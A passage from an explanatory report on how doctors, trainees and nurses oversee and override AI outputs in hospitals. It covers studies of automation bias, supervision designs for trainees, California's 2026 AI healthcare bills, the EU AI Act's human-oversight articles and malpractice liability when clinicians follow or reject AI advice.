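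Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) then planned a second trial to test a remedy, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the result. Seventy-two doctors with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light may have helped mainly by showing doctors which advice to distrust. If so, it would not help when all the models made the same mistake.

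### What trainees gain from correct advice

Keeping trainees away from AI outputs would also do harm, because they may gain the most from correct ones. In *Bridging the experience gap*, junior anaesthetists working alone scored 71 for the safety of their decisions, and seniors scored 94. Juniors who used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, scored 90, not significantly different from the seniors' score.

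*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for finding collapsed lungs, draws on other research to argue that a correct alert helps junior doctors most and an incorrect one can harm them most. But in the study itself, emergency medicine specialists also improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases with the AI. They had missed many of these cases unaided, so a senior doctor's sign-off alone would not have guaranteed the right answer.

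### Preliminary reports and levels of supervision

Teaching hospitals already let trainees make judgements that are not yet final. Typically, a radiology resident on a night shift writes a preliminary report, and the emergency department acts on it. A senior radiologist reads the scan in the morning and issues the final report. If the two reports differ, somebody must tell the treating doctors, who may already have sent the patient home. A resident's drug order is harder to treat as preliminary, because a nurse may give the drug before a senior doctor has seen the order.

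The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residency programmes, defines three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is with the trainee or, in some circumstances, watches remotely as the trainee works. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is elsewhere but is immediately available for guidance and can come to supervise directly. Under oversight, the senior doctor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. Programmes give trainees more independence as they demonstrate competence.

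These levels specify how closely a senior doctor supervises. A hospital that uses AI must also decide when the trainee sees the output, what she may do with it alone and which cases the senior reviews. The senior's review is more useful if the trainee has formed her own opinion. If she has copied the AI, the senior may believe that she and the AI reached the same conclusion independently.

### Answering before seeing the AI

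In an answer-first design, the trainee reads the scan and records her answer before the software shows its own. She then keeps her answer or changes it. The audit log stores her first and final answers, and a senior doctor sees both before finalising the report.

This design prevents a wrong AI suggestion from influencing the trainee's first look. If her first answer is right and she then changes it because of the AI, the senior can still find the correct answer on record. A senior who sees only the final version would miss the change. The design cannot reveal a mistake that the trainee and the AI make independently.

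Committing to an answer could also make a trainee less willing to accept good advice. Sánchez discusses a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this explanation.

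In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read mammograms unaided and then reassessed them with the AI's output. The researchers considered two groups of five too small for firm conclusions about experience. g-AMIE's reviewing doctors, by contrast, saw the AI's diagnosis first. None of these studies randomly assigned trainees to an order, so the benefit of answering before seeing the AI's output is plausible but unproven.

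Answering first also takes longer and does not suit every tool. It works for a scan the trainee was going to read anyway. But a sepsis alert is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody was about to assess, so hiding it until the trainee has answered would defeat its purpose.

### Accepting a flag but not dismissing it

Under an accept-only rule, the AI flags a finding and the trainee examines it. If she agrees, she accepts the flag and arranges the next test or treatment. If she disagrees, she records her reason, and the flag stays open until a senior doctor decides. If the AI flags nothing, she works as usual.

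Requiring trainees to ring a senior when they disagree with a flag catches correct flags they would have dismissed, but not false flags they accept. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers were especially prone to accept false flags, and Dratsch and colleagues similarly found that inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. The rule may make this worse, since accepting a flag takes one click and disagreeing means ringing a senior, even in the middle of the night.

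Based on figures from Dratsch and colleagues, an inexperienced reader misgraded about 5.7 of the 28 mammograms with correct AI suggestions. She had disagreed with the AI in each of these cases, so a senior who reviewed every disagreement could have corrected her. She also misgraded about 9.6 of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, mostly, it seems, by going along with the AI. As a rough estimate, reviewing disagreements would therefore have caught at least 5.7 of her 15.3 mistakes, or 37%.

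With a more accurate AI, the same review would catch a larger share of mistakes. If only 2 of the 40 suggestions were wrong and she responded in the same way, she would make about 7.7 mistakes by rejecting correct advice and 1.6 where the advice was wrong. The senior would catch at least 83% of them. The best argument for checking trainees' dismissals is that when an AI is usually right, an inexperienced doctor who disagrees with it is usually mistaken. The calculation treats each suggested grade as a flag and the senior as infallible, so a review on a real ward would catch a smaller share.

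The accept-only rule does not help with cases the AI misses. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early residents chose correctly less than half the time when the AI rated a cancer as low risk. If the software had flagged only high-risk cases, the residents would have had no flag to dismiss for these cancers, so no senior would have received a call.

### Sending only disagreements to the senior

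In a disagreement-only design, the trainee and the AI each record an answer and the software compares them. If the answers match, that answer becomes final. If they differ, a senior doctor decides. This saves the senior the most time and, if the senior decides correctly, catches any mistake made by only the trainee or only the AI. But it misses every case where both give the same wrong answer.

In a hypothetical example, a trainee and an AI each call the same 1,000 scans normal or abnormal. The AI is wrong about 100 of them, and the trainee, working alone, is wrong about 200. If her mistakes are spread evenly, 20 of them fall on scans that the AI also got wrong. The two disagree on 260 scans, which the senior settles correctly, but the 20 errors they share become final.

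Some scans are hard for everyone, so the trainee's mistakes will probably not be spread evenly. If she also misreads half of the scans the AI gets wrong, the senior sees 200 disagreements and 50 wrong answers become final.

Now suppose that the trainee sees the AI's answer before giving hers. She follows it on 70 of its 100 mistakes, but its correct answers help her, and she is wrong about only 45 of the other 900 scans. The senior has 75 disagreements to settle, and the 70 wrong answers that the trainee and the AI share become final. Compared with the evenly spread case, uncorrected mistakes have risen from 20 to 70. But the senior's workload has fallen by 71%, and the trainee and the AI now agree on 92.5% of scans instead of 74%, and a manager could easily take both of these changes as signs of success.

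A hospital that uses this design should therefore hide the AI's answer until the trainee has given hers. It also needs a senior to reread a random sample of the scans on which the trainee and the AI agreed, without seeing either answer. In the evenly spread case, rereading a tenth of the 740 agreed scans would find about two of the 20 shared mistakes. Like the 10% recheck of cervical smears, the reread would mainly measure how often mistakes occur.

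### Learning to judge AI outputs

A trainee who never judges AI output may never learn how to. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, distinguish three ways in which relying on AI for complex tasks could damage skill. "Deskilling" is losing a skill, "never-skilling" is failing to develop an essential one, and "mis-skilling" is learning the AI's mistakes. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

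The direct evidence concerns deskilling among experienced doctors. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, who look for bowel growths that could become cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, that weakens the case for relying on senior doctors to check trainees, because those whose own skills have faded will be less reliable.

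Never-skilling is much harder to study because researchers would have to follow trainees for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, reports that the studies it covers rarely discussed deskilling and did not systematically track it over time. The worry about trainees is reasonable but largely untested.

What helps a trainee learn may harm the patient she treats today. If a second-year resident misses a woman's cancer, that woman gains nothing from what the resident learns. But later patients will depend on that resident when she is the senior, perhaps on a night when the AI is wrong and nobody is available to countersign.

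Hospitals can reduce this conflict by having the trainee record her own judgement on every AI output, including whether she would dismiss it, while a senior doctor finalises the decision. The senior's review protects the patient, and the trainee gets practice, provided somebody tells her what the senior decided and why. This takes more of the senior's time than the disagreement-only design. It also works less well at night, when other staff may act on a preliminary report for hours before a senior reviews it.

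Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method, DEFT-AI, for the conversation between trainee and supervisor. Hill lists the steps in a set of teaching slides, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*. The supervisor asks the trainee to explain her own reasoning and what she asked the AI, then to give the evidence for and against her conclusion. The trainee reflects on where she and the AI differed and which was right. The supervisor then teaches whatever was missing and advises her on how to use the AI safely. A trainee who is allowed only to accept flags could still have this conversation, but she might have less reason to form her own view beforehand.

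A senior doctor may not always correct a trainee's error. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A trainee who has learned not to defer to software may still follow a consultant's wrong advice.

A department could let trainees dismiss flags on their own based on tested skill instead of year of training. It could test them on old cases with known outcomes and deliberately wrong AI outputs, much as Dratsch and colleagues did, and give permission to those who reliably notice the errors. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that trainees periodically review cases without AI.

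### Comparing override rates by seniority

Kirchhoff and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that develops diagnostic software, recommend that hospitals report override rates separately by seniority, specialty and professional role. If a senior specialist overrides most alerts and a junior doctor accepts most of them, the hospital may have two problems that a combined rate would hide.

A department's override rate can match the AI's error rate even when trainees accept most of the wrong advice they receive. In a hypothetical department, doctors received 1,000 AI outputs in a month, of which 10% were wrong, and overrode 100. Trainees handled 700 of the outputs and overrode 21, while seniors handled 300 and overrode 79. If 10% of the outputs were wrong in each group, the trainees accepted at least 49 of their 70 wrong outputs. The seniors had 30 wrong outputs, so they overrode at least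 49 correct ones. The trainees need help recognising the AI's mistakes, and the seniors may be ignoring useful advice.

Trainees do not always override advice less often than senior doctors. At the academic emergency department with 102,887 medication alerts, residents overrode slightly more of them than faculty did. Doctors may respond differently to an alert about a drug they have already chosen than to a suggested reading of a scan they are still unsure about. A hospital should therefore measure override rates separately for each tool.

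Even when override rates are reported separately for trainees and seniors, they need to be checked against a sample of charts. Sánchez warns that a rate near zero may mean uncritical acceptance, but may also mean that the AI is accurate, the cases are simple or the workflow leaves no opportunity to disagree. Seniors may also get harder cases, in which the AI is wrong more often. A reviewer who does not know who made each decision could judge a sample from both groups and count accepted wrong outputs separately from overridden correct ones.

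If trainees could accept the AI's advice but not dismiss it without a senior, their override rate would be zero, however often they disagreed with the AI. To assess their judgement, the hospital would have to log each dismissal they proposed and what the senior decided.

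## California's 2026 bills and the EU rule on human oversight

A hospital can decide whether a nurse or a trainee may dismiss an AI's flag, and can later change that policy. In 2026 California's legislators tried to settle part of this question by law. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals to allow licensed professionals to use their own judgement. The same day he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected staff from punishment for using that judgement to disagree with an AI output. The European Union's AI Act requires hospitals to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI, but does not specify their profession.

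### Insurance denials under SB 1120

California had already limited how insurers use AI in utilisation review, the check on whether a treatment is medically necessary before the insurer pays for it. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (September 2024) reported that Governor Newsom had signed a law on the subject. Under that law, SB 1120, insurers may use AI to help with these reviews, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

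The law requires a clinician only where the decision could leave a patient without treatment, so an insurer may still let software approve a request. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* notes that several states now prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician. These laws govern payment decisions and do not affect what a nurse may do with a sepsis alert.

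### What AB 1979 requires

From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices in California must take "reasonable steps" to protect professional judgement whenever an AI output informs a patient's care. They must ensure that a licensed provider, acting within their scope of practice, "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), covers AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, such as a sepsis score. It excludes systems for appointments, reminders and payments, provided the task does not need a licence.

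The law also bans two uses of AI. A facility may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that only a licensed person may perform. A California clinic therefore could not copy the later phases of Utah's pilot, in which software renews prescriptions before any doctor has reviewed them. A facility also may not use AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function. For example, it could not replace a nurse's assessment with one by an unlicensed assistant following instructions from a tablet.

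The bans do not prevent trainees from using AI tools in a supervised course or training programme while they work towards a licence. This exception does not specify how close the supervision must be, or whether trainees may dismiss an AI output on their own.

AB 1979 protects nurses as well as doctors, because it counts anyone licensed under the state's health professions code as a provider. But it requires only that "a" licensed provider keep the ability to exercise judgement. If a hospital required a nurse to get a doctor's approval before overriding a sepsis alert, it could argue that the doctor had kept the judgement the law protects. The nurse could reply that assessing her patient is within her own scope of practice, so the hospital must protect her judgement too. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts AB 1979 under the heading "The Clinician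 Makes the Final Call", but the law's wording supports either reading of which clinician that is.

### How amendments narrowed AB 1979

An early version of the bill contained a much broader ban, which would have stopped facilities from using AI to "replace" a licensed professional's judgement (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). Opposition from hospitals, insurers and technology companies led to two rounds of softer wording.

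| Version | What a hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Not use AI to replace a professional's judgement |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on an AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on one |
| 2 July and final | Take reasonable steps so that a professional keeps the ability to exercise independent judgement; not let AI perform a licensed function independently |

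The change from "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise" matters most for a doctor who approves AI drafts. Suppose she signs 60 drafts in an hour without reading them. Under the April version, her hospital would have broken the law, because it had to ensure that she used her own judgement. Under the final version, the hospital could argue that she was free to reject any of them. That argument would be weaker if the hospital had scheduled 60 reviews an hour, since a doctor with one minute per draft may not have the ability to judge each one.

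Hospitals had a sensible objection to the April wording. *Vote NO on AB 1979*, by the California Hospital Association's vice president for state advocacy (Farouk, 2026), argued that the bill would make a hospital legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. The association represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems. Although a hospital cannot make a doctor think, it can decide how many cases she reviews, whether the software has a button for disagreement, and what happens to her if she presses it. A duty to take reasonable steps fits those powers better than a duty to guarantee how she thinks.

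Farouk also complained that the definitions covered almost everything clinicians do with AI, including a discharge summary drafted by software that listens to the consultation. The April version's definition of a clinical decision included educating patients and handing over their care to a colleague. The final law has no such list, and it exempts documentation and communication that do not involve professional judgement.

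In a statement that the Medical Board of California quotes in its August analysis, Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1979, said that keeping a human in the loop was no panacea. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model. The final law still depends on a human who is able to disagree with the AI, and it does not require hospitals to check how often their staff notice its mistakes.

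### Who enforces it, and how much it changes

The main duty falls on facilities, but the enforcement provisions mostly concern individuals. The Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board handles a violation by a physician. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the board for that profession may ask a court for an injunction. Other regulators keep their existing powers. The April version would have treated violations as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, but the final version dropped this. The final version gives a nurse no procedure of her own for complaining that her hospital has overruled her judgement.

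AB 1979 partly restates existing law. The Medical Board of California explains that only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state, so AI already could not lawfully diagnose or treat patients. The bill explicitly extends this principle to every licensed clinical function, including nursing, and addresses it to the organisations that buy the software.

It is unclear whether any hospital will have to stop using an AI tool. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report based on the Mercury News, reports that neither Bonta's spokesperson nor the nurses' union could name a current use of AI that the law would ban. According to the same report, the California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 doctors, was neutral on the final bill after opposing earlier versions. The hospital association's page on *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) also lists the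 association's position as neutral.

A dispute at Kaiser Permanente could show how AB 1979's ban on independent AI works. World Journal reports that in July the National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to state and federal authorities about an algorithm that assesses people seeking mental health care. The union alleges that the algorithm recommends a level of care without oversight by a licensed clinician. Kaiser did not respond to questions about the complaint but maintained that its clinicians, not its technology, make care decisions. Under AB 1979, a regulator would have to decide whether choosing a level of care requires a licence and whether the software makes that choice "independently", a term the law does not define.

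### What AB 2575 contained by the end

The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills, but only AB 2575 dealt with what happens to a nurse after she disagrees. Legislators amended it so often that descriptions of it can be misleading. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text of 4 September, but its summary still lists a notice to staff and a ban on replacing their judgement, neither of which was in that text.

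The notice was in the bill when the Assembly first passed it. Hospitals would have had to tell everyone who used or viewed an AI output that staff in direct patient care could override it, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). A worker could do so if she judged, within her scope of practice, that the override was appropriate for the patient or necessary to meet professional standards or the law. The draft in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows that by 18 June legislators had replaced this requirement with a duty to provide information on request. Staff could have asked for a list of the hospital's AI tools and a summary of how each one worked, what its limits were and how its developer had tested it.

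The final version had neither the notice nor the list. Nurses such as Melissa Beebe, who was unsure whether she could override an alert without a doctor's approval, would probably have gained more from a plain notice than from a summary of how the software was tested. SB 503, which Newsom did sign, requires developers to document a tool's intended uses, risks and training data. They have to give this material to the organisation that deploys the tool, so a nurse may still have to ask her manager for it.

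What remained of AB 2575 was a ban on retaliation and a limit on what companies and hospitals could argue in court.

### The ban on retaliation

Under the final text, an employer could not retaliate or discriminate against a nurse or other worker in direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an AI output. The protection applied only if the worker was using her professional judgement within her scope of practice.

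Staff would still have had to meet the standard of care (the skill and care that a reasonably careful colleague would show in the same situation), exercise independent judgement and follow their employer's written policies. To prevent a way round the ban, the bill would have stopped employers from relying on a policy that required staff to accept an AI output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it.

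A worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The commissioner could investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue the employer.

Many cases would have depended on the word "solely". If a hospital suspended a nurse only because she dismissed the software's alert about a patient, it would have broken the rule. If she dismissed the alert without looking at the patient, the hospital could have suspended her for failing to assess him.

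Now suppose she examined him carefully but wrote her note two hours late, and the hospital gives the late note as its reason for suspending her. If 40 nurses wrote late notes that year and the hospital suspended only the one who had overridden an alert, the note looks like a pretext. The commissioner could conclude that the override was the only real reason. But if the hospital regularly suspends nurses for late notes, and her override merely made the managers less forgiving, it had two reasons. She would probably lose, even if following the alert would have saved her shifts.

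### Superseding cause

The other part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by injured patients. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between a person's mistake and the harm that followed, so that the person is not liable for the harm.

For example, a company sells a hospital a sepsis tool with a fault that makes it ignore the latest blood pressure reading. A septic patient gets a low score, the nurse accepts it, and the patient dies. When his family sues, the company admits the fault but argues that any competent nurse would have seen how ill he was and overridden the score. The company pays nothing if the court agrees that her failure to do so was a superseding cause.

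AB 2575 would have prevented anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed an AI system from escaping liability for harm by arguing that a member of staff should have stopped it. Including those who "selected or deployed" the system would have covered hospitals as well as software companies. California already bars a related defence. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

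The company could still have blamed the nurse for part of the harm. The bill allowed evidence about other people's share of the fault, whether the software caused the injury, and precautions such as clear warnings of the tool's limits. Suppose the family's losses come to $1 million and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the company, 10% on the hospital and 30% on the nurse. Leaving aside special rules on damages, the company would owe $600,000. If its lawyers persuaded the jury that the nurse was 70% at fault and the company 20%, it would owe $200,000. If it succeeded with a superseding cause defence, it would owe nothing.

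The bar might have changed few verdicts. A later mistake usually breaks the legal link between an earlier fault and the harm only if the mistake was hard to foresee, and a company that sells risk scores can easily foresee that a busy nurse will trust one. But the bar would have spared patients the cost of litigating the question.

It also did not apply to malpractice claims against licensed people who provide direct care. A doctor who had chosen the software for her own practice could still have used the defence if a patient sued her personally.

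### The nurses' argument

Nurses who supported AB 2575 argued that the company and the hospital can blame a nurse for not catching the error if she follows a wrong output, and that her employer can punish her for breaking protocol if she overrides it. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes the bill as a right to override unsafe outputs without fear of retaliation and a safeguard against companies that would "scapegoat" a worker. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said that employers wanted machines to overrule nurses and wanted nurses to "stay quiet about it".

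The final wording only partly addressed the complaint about punishment. It would have helped a nurse whose manager openly disciplined her for disagreeing with the software, but less so if the manager cited a genuine fault elsewhere in her work, and there are often such faults on a busy ward. She might also have had trouble proving the manager's motive without seeing how the hospital had treated her colleagues.

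The bill would have barred an employer from punishing a nurse solely for relying on an AI output. But the patient could still have sued her, the nursing board could have investigated her, and the software company could have asked a jury to put most of the fault on her. The California Nurses Association's fact sheet, *A.B. 2575* (2026), describes the bill's aim as ensuring that developers and deployers "can be held responsible for harm".

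### The hospitals' and doctors' argument

A coalition of hospitals, doctors, insurers and other health companies asked senators to reject the bill. In their letter of 18 August, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), they warned that the bill would give a health worker "unrestrained authority" to override an output without review or supervision. They also warned that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's cases and may recommend training or limits on that person's practice.

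Senators amended the bill again after that letter, on 20, 21 and 28 August. The letter had objected at length to the burden of disclosing information about each tool, and the final text does not require any disclosure.

The final text also limited everyone's authority to override an output. A nurse, for example, could do so only within her scope of practice, so she could not have ruled out sepsis on a doctor's behalf or cancelled a doctor's order. Her hospital could still have required her to call a doctor before dismissing an alert, because she could follow that rule and still disagree. A rule that the doctor had to agree first would have been more doubtful, because it would have required her to refrain from overriding until then, and the bill gave no weight to policies that made staff refrain.

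Their objection about peer review was stronger, but it needs qualification. The final text kept the duty to comply with the medical staff's bylaws, under which hospitals usually run peer review. If reviewers found that a doctor had dismissed an alert without reading the chart, the hospital could have restricted her for careless work, since the override would not have been its only reason. The commissioner could have considered that evidence, and the resulting decision would not have bound a court or a licensing board.

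The hospital would still have run a risk by suspending a worker. The worker could have filed a complaint, and the commissioner could have ordered temporary relief to preserve the status quo during the investigation. That might have put a clinician back on the ward before anyone had decided whether she was safe. A cautious hospital might have hesitated to suspend someone whose judgement really was poor. The bill had no separate procedure for urgent safety cases.

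After the veto, the hospital association's page on *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* still described the bill as prohibiting adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is true for a nurse whose careful, defensible decision turned out badly, if the hospital's only complaint was that she had overridden the AI, but not for a nurse whose care fell below the professional standard. The Shenzhen ward's liability rule is harsher on a careful doctor because it states no exception for a reasonable mistake.

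A hospital could have reduced the legal risk by reviewing a random sample of all AI outputs, whether staff had followed or overridden them. Reviewing cases only when staff override the software can look like retaliation.

### The votes and the veto

AB 2575 passed the Assembly on 27 May by 48 votes to 15. According to LegiScan, the Senate refused to pass it on 28 August, with 18 senators in favour, 10 against and 12 not voting. A bill needs the votes of 21 of the 40 senators. The Senate agreed unanimously to reconsider and passed the amended bill on 31 August. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the same day by 51 votes to 16.

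According to Holland & Knight, Newsom said he issued the veto because the "solely based on" test was impractical as a standard of evidence and because the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care.

Both objections have some force, though the bill tried to meet the second by stating that the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. In the case of the late note, the commissioner could have compared the nurse with the 39 colleagues whom the hospital did not suspend, which requires no medical knowledge. But if the hospital claims that it suspended her because no competent nurse would have dismissed that alert, the commissioner can hardly decide whether this was the real reason without some idea of whether a competent nurse would have dismissed it. Legislators could let the commissioner ask the nursing or medical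 board for an opinion in such cases, which would answer Newsom's objection but slow the investigation.

Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary on the four healthcare AI bills the governor signed or vetoed that day, that the veto message did not explain his view of the limit on the superseding cause defence. A future bill could separate that limit from the Labor Commissioner's role, since the Commissioner would have had no part in lawsuits by patients.

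Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In the Assembly that means 54 votes, three more than AB 2575 got in August. Overrides are rare, and legislators are more likely to try again with a new bill, as Newsom invited them to. AB 2575 was already a second attempt. LegiScan's *CA AB858* (2022) records the September 2022 veto of an earlier bill on health information technology, clinical guidelines and workers' rights.

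Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have required a licensed professional to review and approve an AI's therapeutic decisions, diagnoses and triage in psychotherapy. National Law Review reports that opponents thought clinicians would have to keep signing off routine activity. For example, Nonalgorithmic says the bill would have let software score a mental health questionnaire but only a professional interpret it. Newsom thought the bill was so broad that it would harm legitimate clinical tools. California will therefore let a clinic decide which outputs need a signature, as long as the AI does not independently do work that requires a licence.

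### What a nurse can rely on after the veto

A Californian nurse who overrides an AI output in 2027 will have some indirect protection. If her hospital disciplines staff whenever they disagree with the software, a regulator could conclude that the hospital has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement, as AB 1979 requires. But AB 1979 doesn't entitle her to get back her job or her lost pay.

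Unions did better with other bills. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor signed limits on the use of AI to dismiss, override or monitor workers. One of the new laws, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Holland & Knight explains that an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone and must have a person corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a hospital's software ranked nurses by how often they overrode alerts, a manager could not suspend the nurse at the top of the list because of the ranking alone. The manager could suspend her after reading the charts and concluding that her overrides were unwise.

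Nurses can also bargain for a rule that the law does not provide, as they did at Keck Medicine over nursing hours. Such an agreement can name the role, the software and the decision, which is hard to do in a state law covering every clinic in California. However, it protects only the staff it covers.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 deals with design. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

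- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its outputs correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

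Neither article mentions doctors or nurses. National law still determines who may diagnose or prescribe, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their staff. A European hospital could therefore send sepsis alerts to the bedside nurse, as UC San Diego does, or ask doctors to rule on them, as Johns Hopkins does.

The requirement for authority limits how a hospital can combine these arrangements. If a hospital names the bedside nurse as the overseer but lets her dismiss nothing without a doctor's approval, she lacks the power Article 14 describes to override an output. The hospital could satisfy the Act by giving her that power, or by naming the doctor as the overseer and leaving the nurse to pass alerts on. The Act makes it harder for a hospital to hold someone responsible for an AI system whose outputs she has no authority to override, but it does not favour the nurse's judgement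 over the doctor's.

Article 14 has a two-person rule for one use of AI, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis or treatment plan, so any countersignature requirement has to come from national law or hospital policy.

Article 26's duty to provide training could make a practical difference. Few of the Romanian nurses whom Clej and colleagues surveyed had received formal training on their hospital's AI tools. If Article 26 applied to those tools, the hospital could not assign their oversight to untrained nurses. AB 1979 does not require training and relies instead on the professional licence, which a nurse who qualified in 2005 earned without learning about sepsis algorithms.

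| Rule | Who must be able to decide | Protection for staff who override | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | A licensed clinician, for denials on medical necessity | None | In force |
| AB 1979 | A licensed provider within their scope of practice | Indirect, through the hospital's duty to preserve judgement | From 1 January 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Staff in direct patient care, within their scope of practice | Ban on retaliation based solely on an override or on reliance | Vetoed |
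| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whoever the hospital assigns, with competence, training, authority and support | No specific ban on retaliation | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

Like AB 1979, the EU articles give a person the power to disagree but don't specify what her employer may do to her afterwards. A hospital that punished an overseer for a reasonable override might struggle to show that it had really given her authority. But that would be a matter for regulators, and she would have to seek her own remedy under employment law.

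### When the EU duties begin

The EU had planned to apply these duties in August 2026 and August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them. The new date depends on why the Act classes a system as high-risk.

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance.

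The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, including medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. EU device rules require this assessment for most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment, so the later date covers many of the tools that hospital staff accept or override, such as software that marks possible cancers on a scan. Some emergency triage software may fall under both dates, and a hospital that buys it would be wise to prepare for the earlier one.

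Until then, Article 26 will not require a European hospital to name a trained overseer for its AI medical devices. The hospital's duties under device law, national licensing rules and employment law still apply.

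## How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the AI

AB 2575 would have limited the defences open to software companies and hospitals when a patient sued over an AI error. Since the veto, Californian patients depend mainly on negligence law, like patients in the rest of the United States. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024) wrote in *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* that no court had yet directly decided how an AI system changes the care the law expects of a doctor. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

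### What an injured patient has to prove

A patient who sues for negligence must show it is more likely than not that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the clinician breached it, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. A doctor or nurse looking after a patient normally owes her this duty. Clinicians breach it by falling below the standard of care, which for a doctor is the care that competent colleagues in the same specialty would provide with the same resources.

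A malpractice claim can fail even when the mistake is obvious, if the mistake probably didn't cause the harm. Suppose a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert without looking at the patient, who dies. If immediate antibiotics would have given the patient only a 30% chance of survival, he would probably have died anyway. His family may then lose, although some states allow partial compensation for a lost chance.

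### Four outcomes of AI advice

Price and colleagues first applied these rules to AI in a 2019 article in the medical journal JAMA. In 2024 they used the example of a patient with migraines whose doctor must choose between the standard drug and an unusual one with potentially severe side effects. The table simplifies their analysis by assuming that one choice helps the patient and the other injures her.

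| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | No injury, so no liability | Injury. Liability is likely if the AI advised standard care, and unlikely under current law if it advised unusual care |
| AI is wrong | Injury. Liability is likely if the AI advised unusual care, and unlikely if it advised standard care | No injury, so no liability |

In both cells with an injury, the outcome depends on whether the doctor gave standard care. A doctor who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to give the standard treatment even when the AI recommends a better one.

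This could change if following AI advice becomes part of the standard of care. In 2019, Price and colleagues expected that doctors would be able to defend unusual treatment by citing AI advice well before courts blamed them for rejecting it, as HealthExec reported. In 2024 they still thought courts were unlikely to start blaming doctors for this soon, because the law usually protects a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of colleagues.

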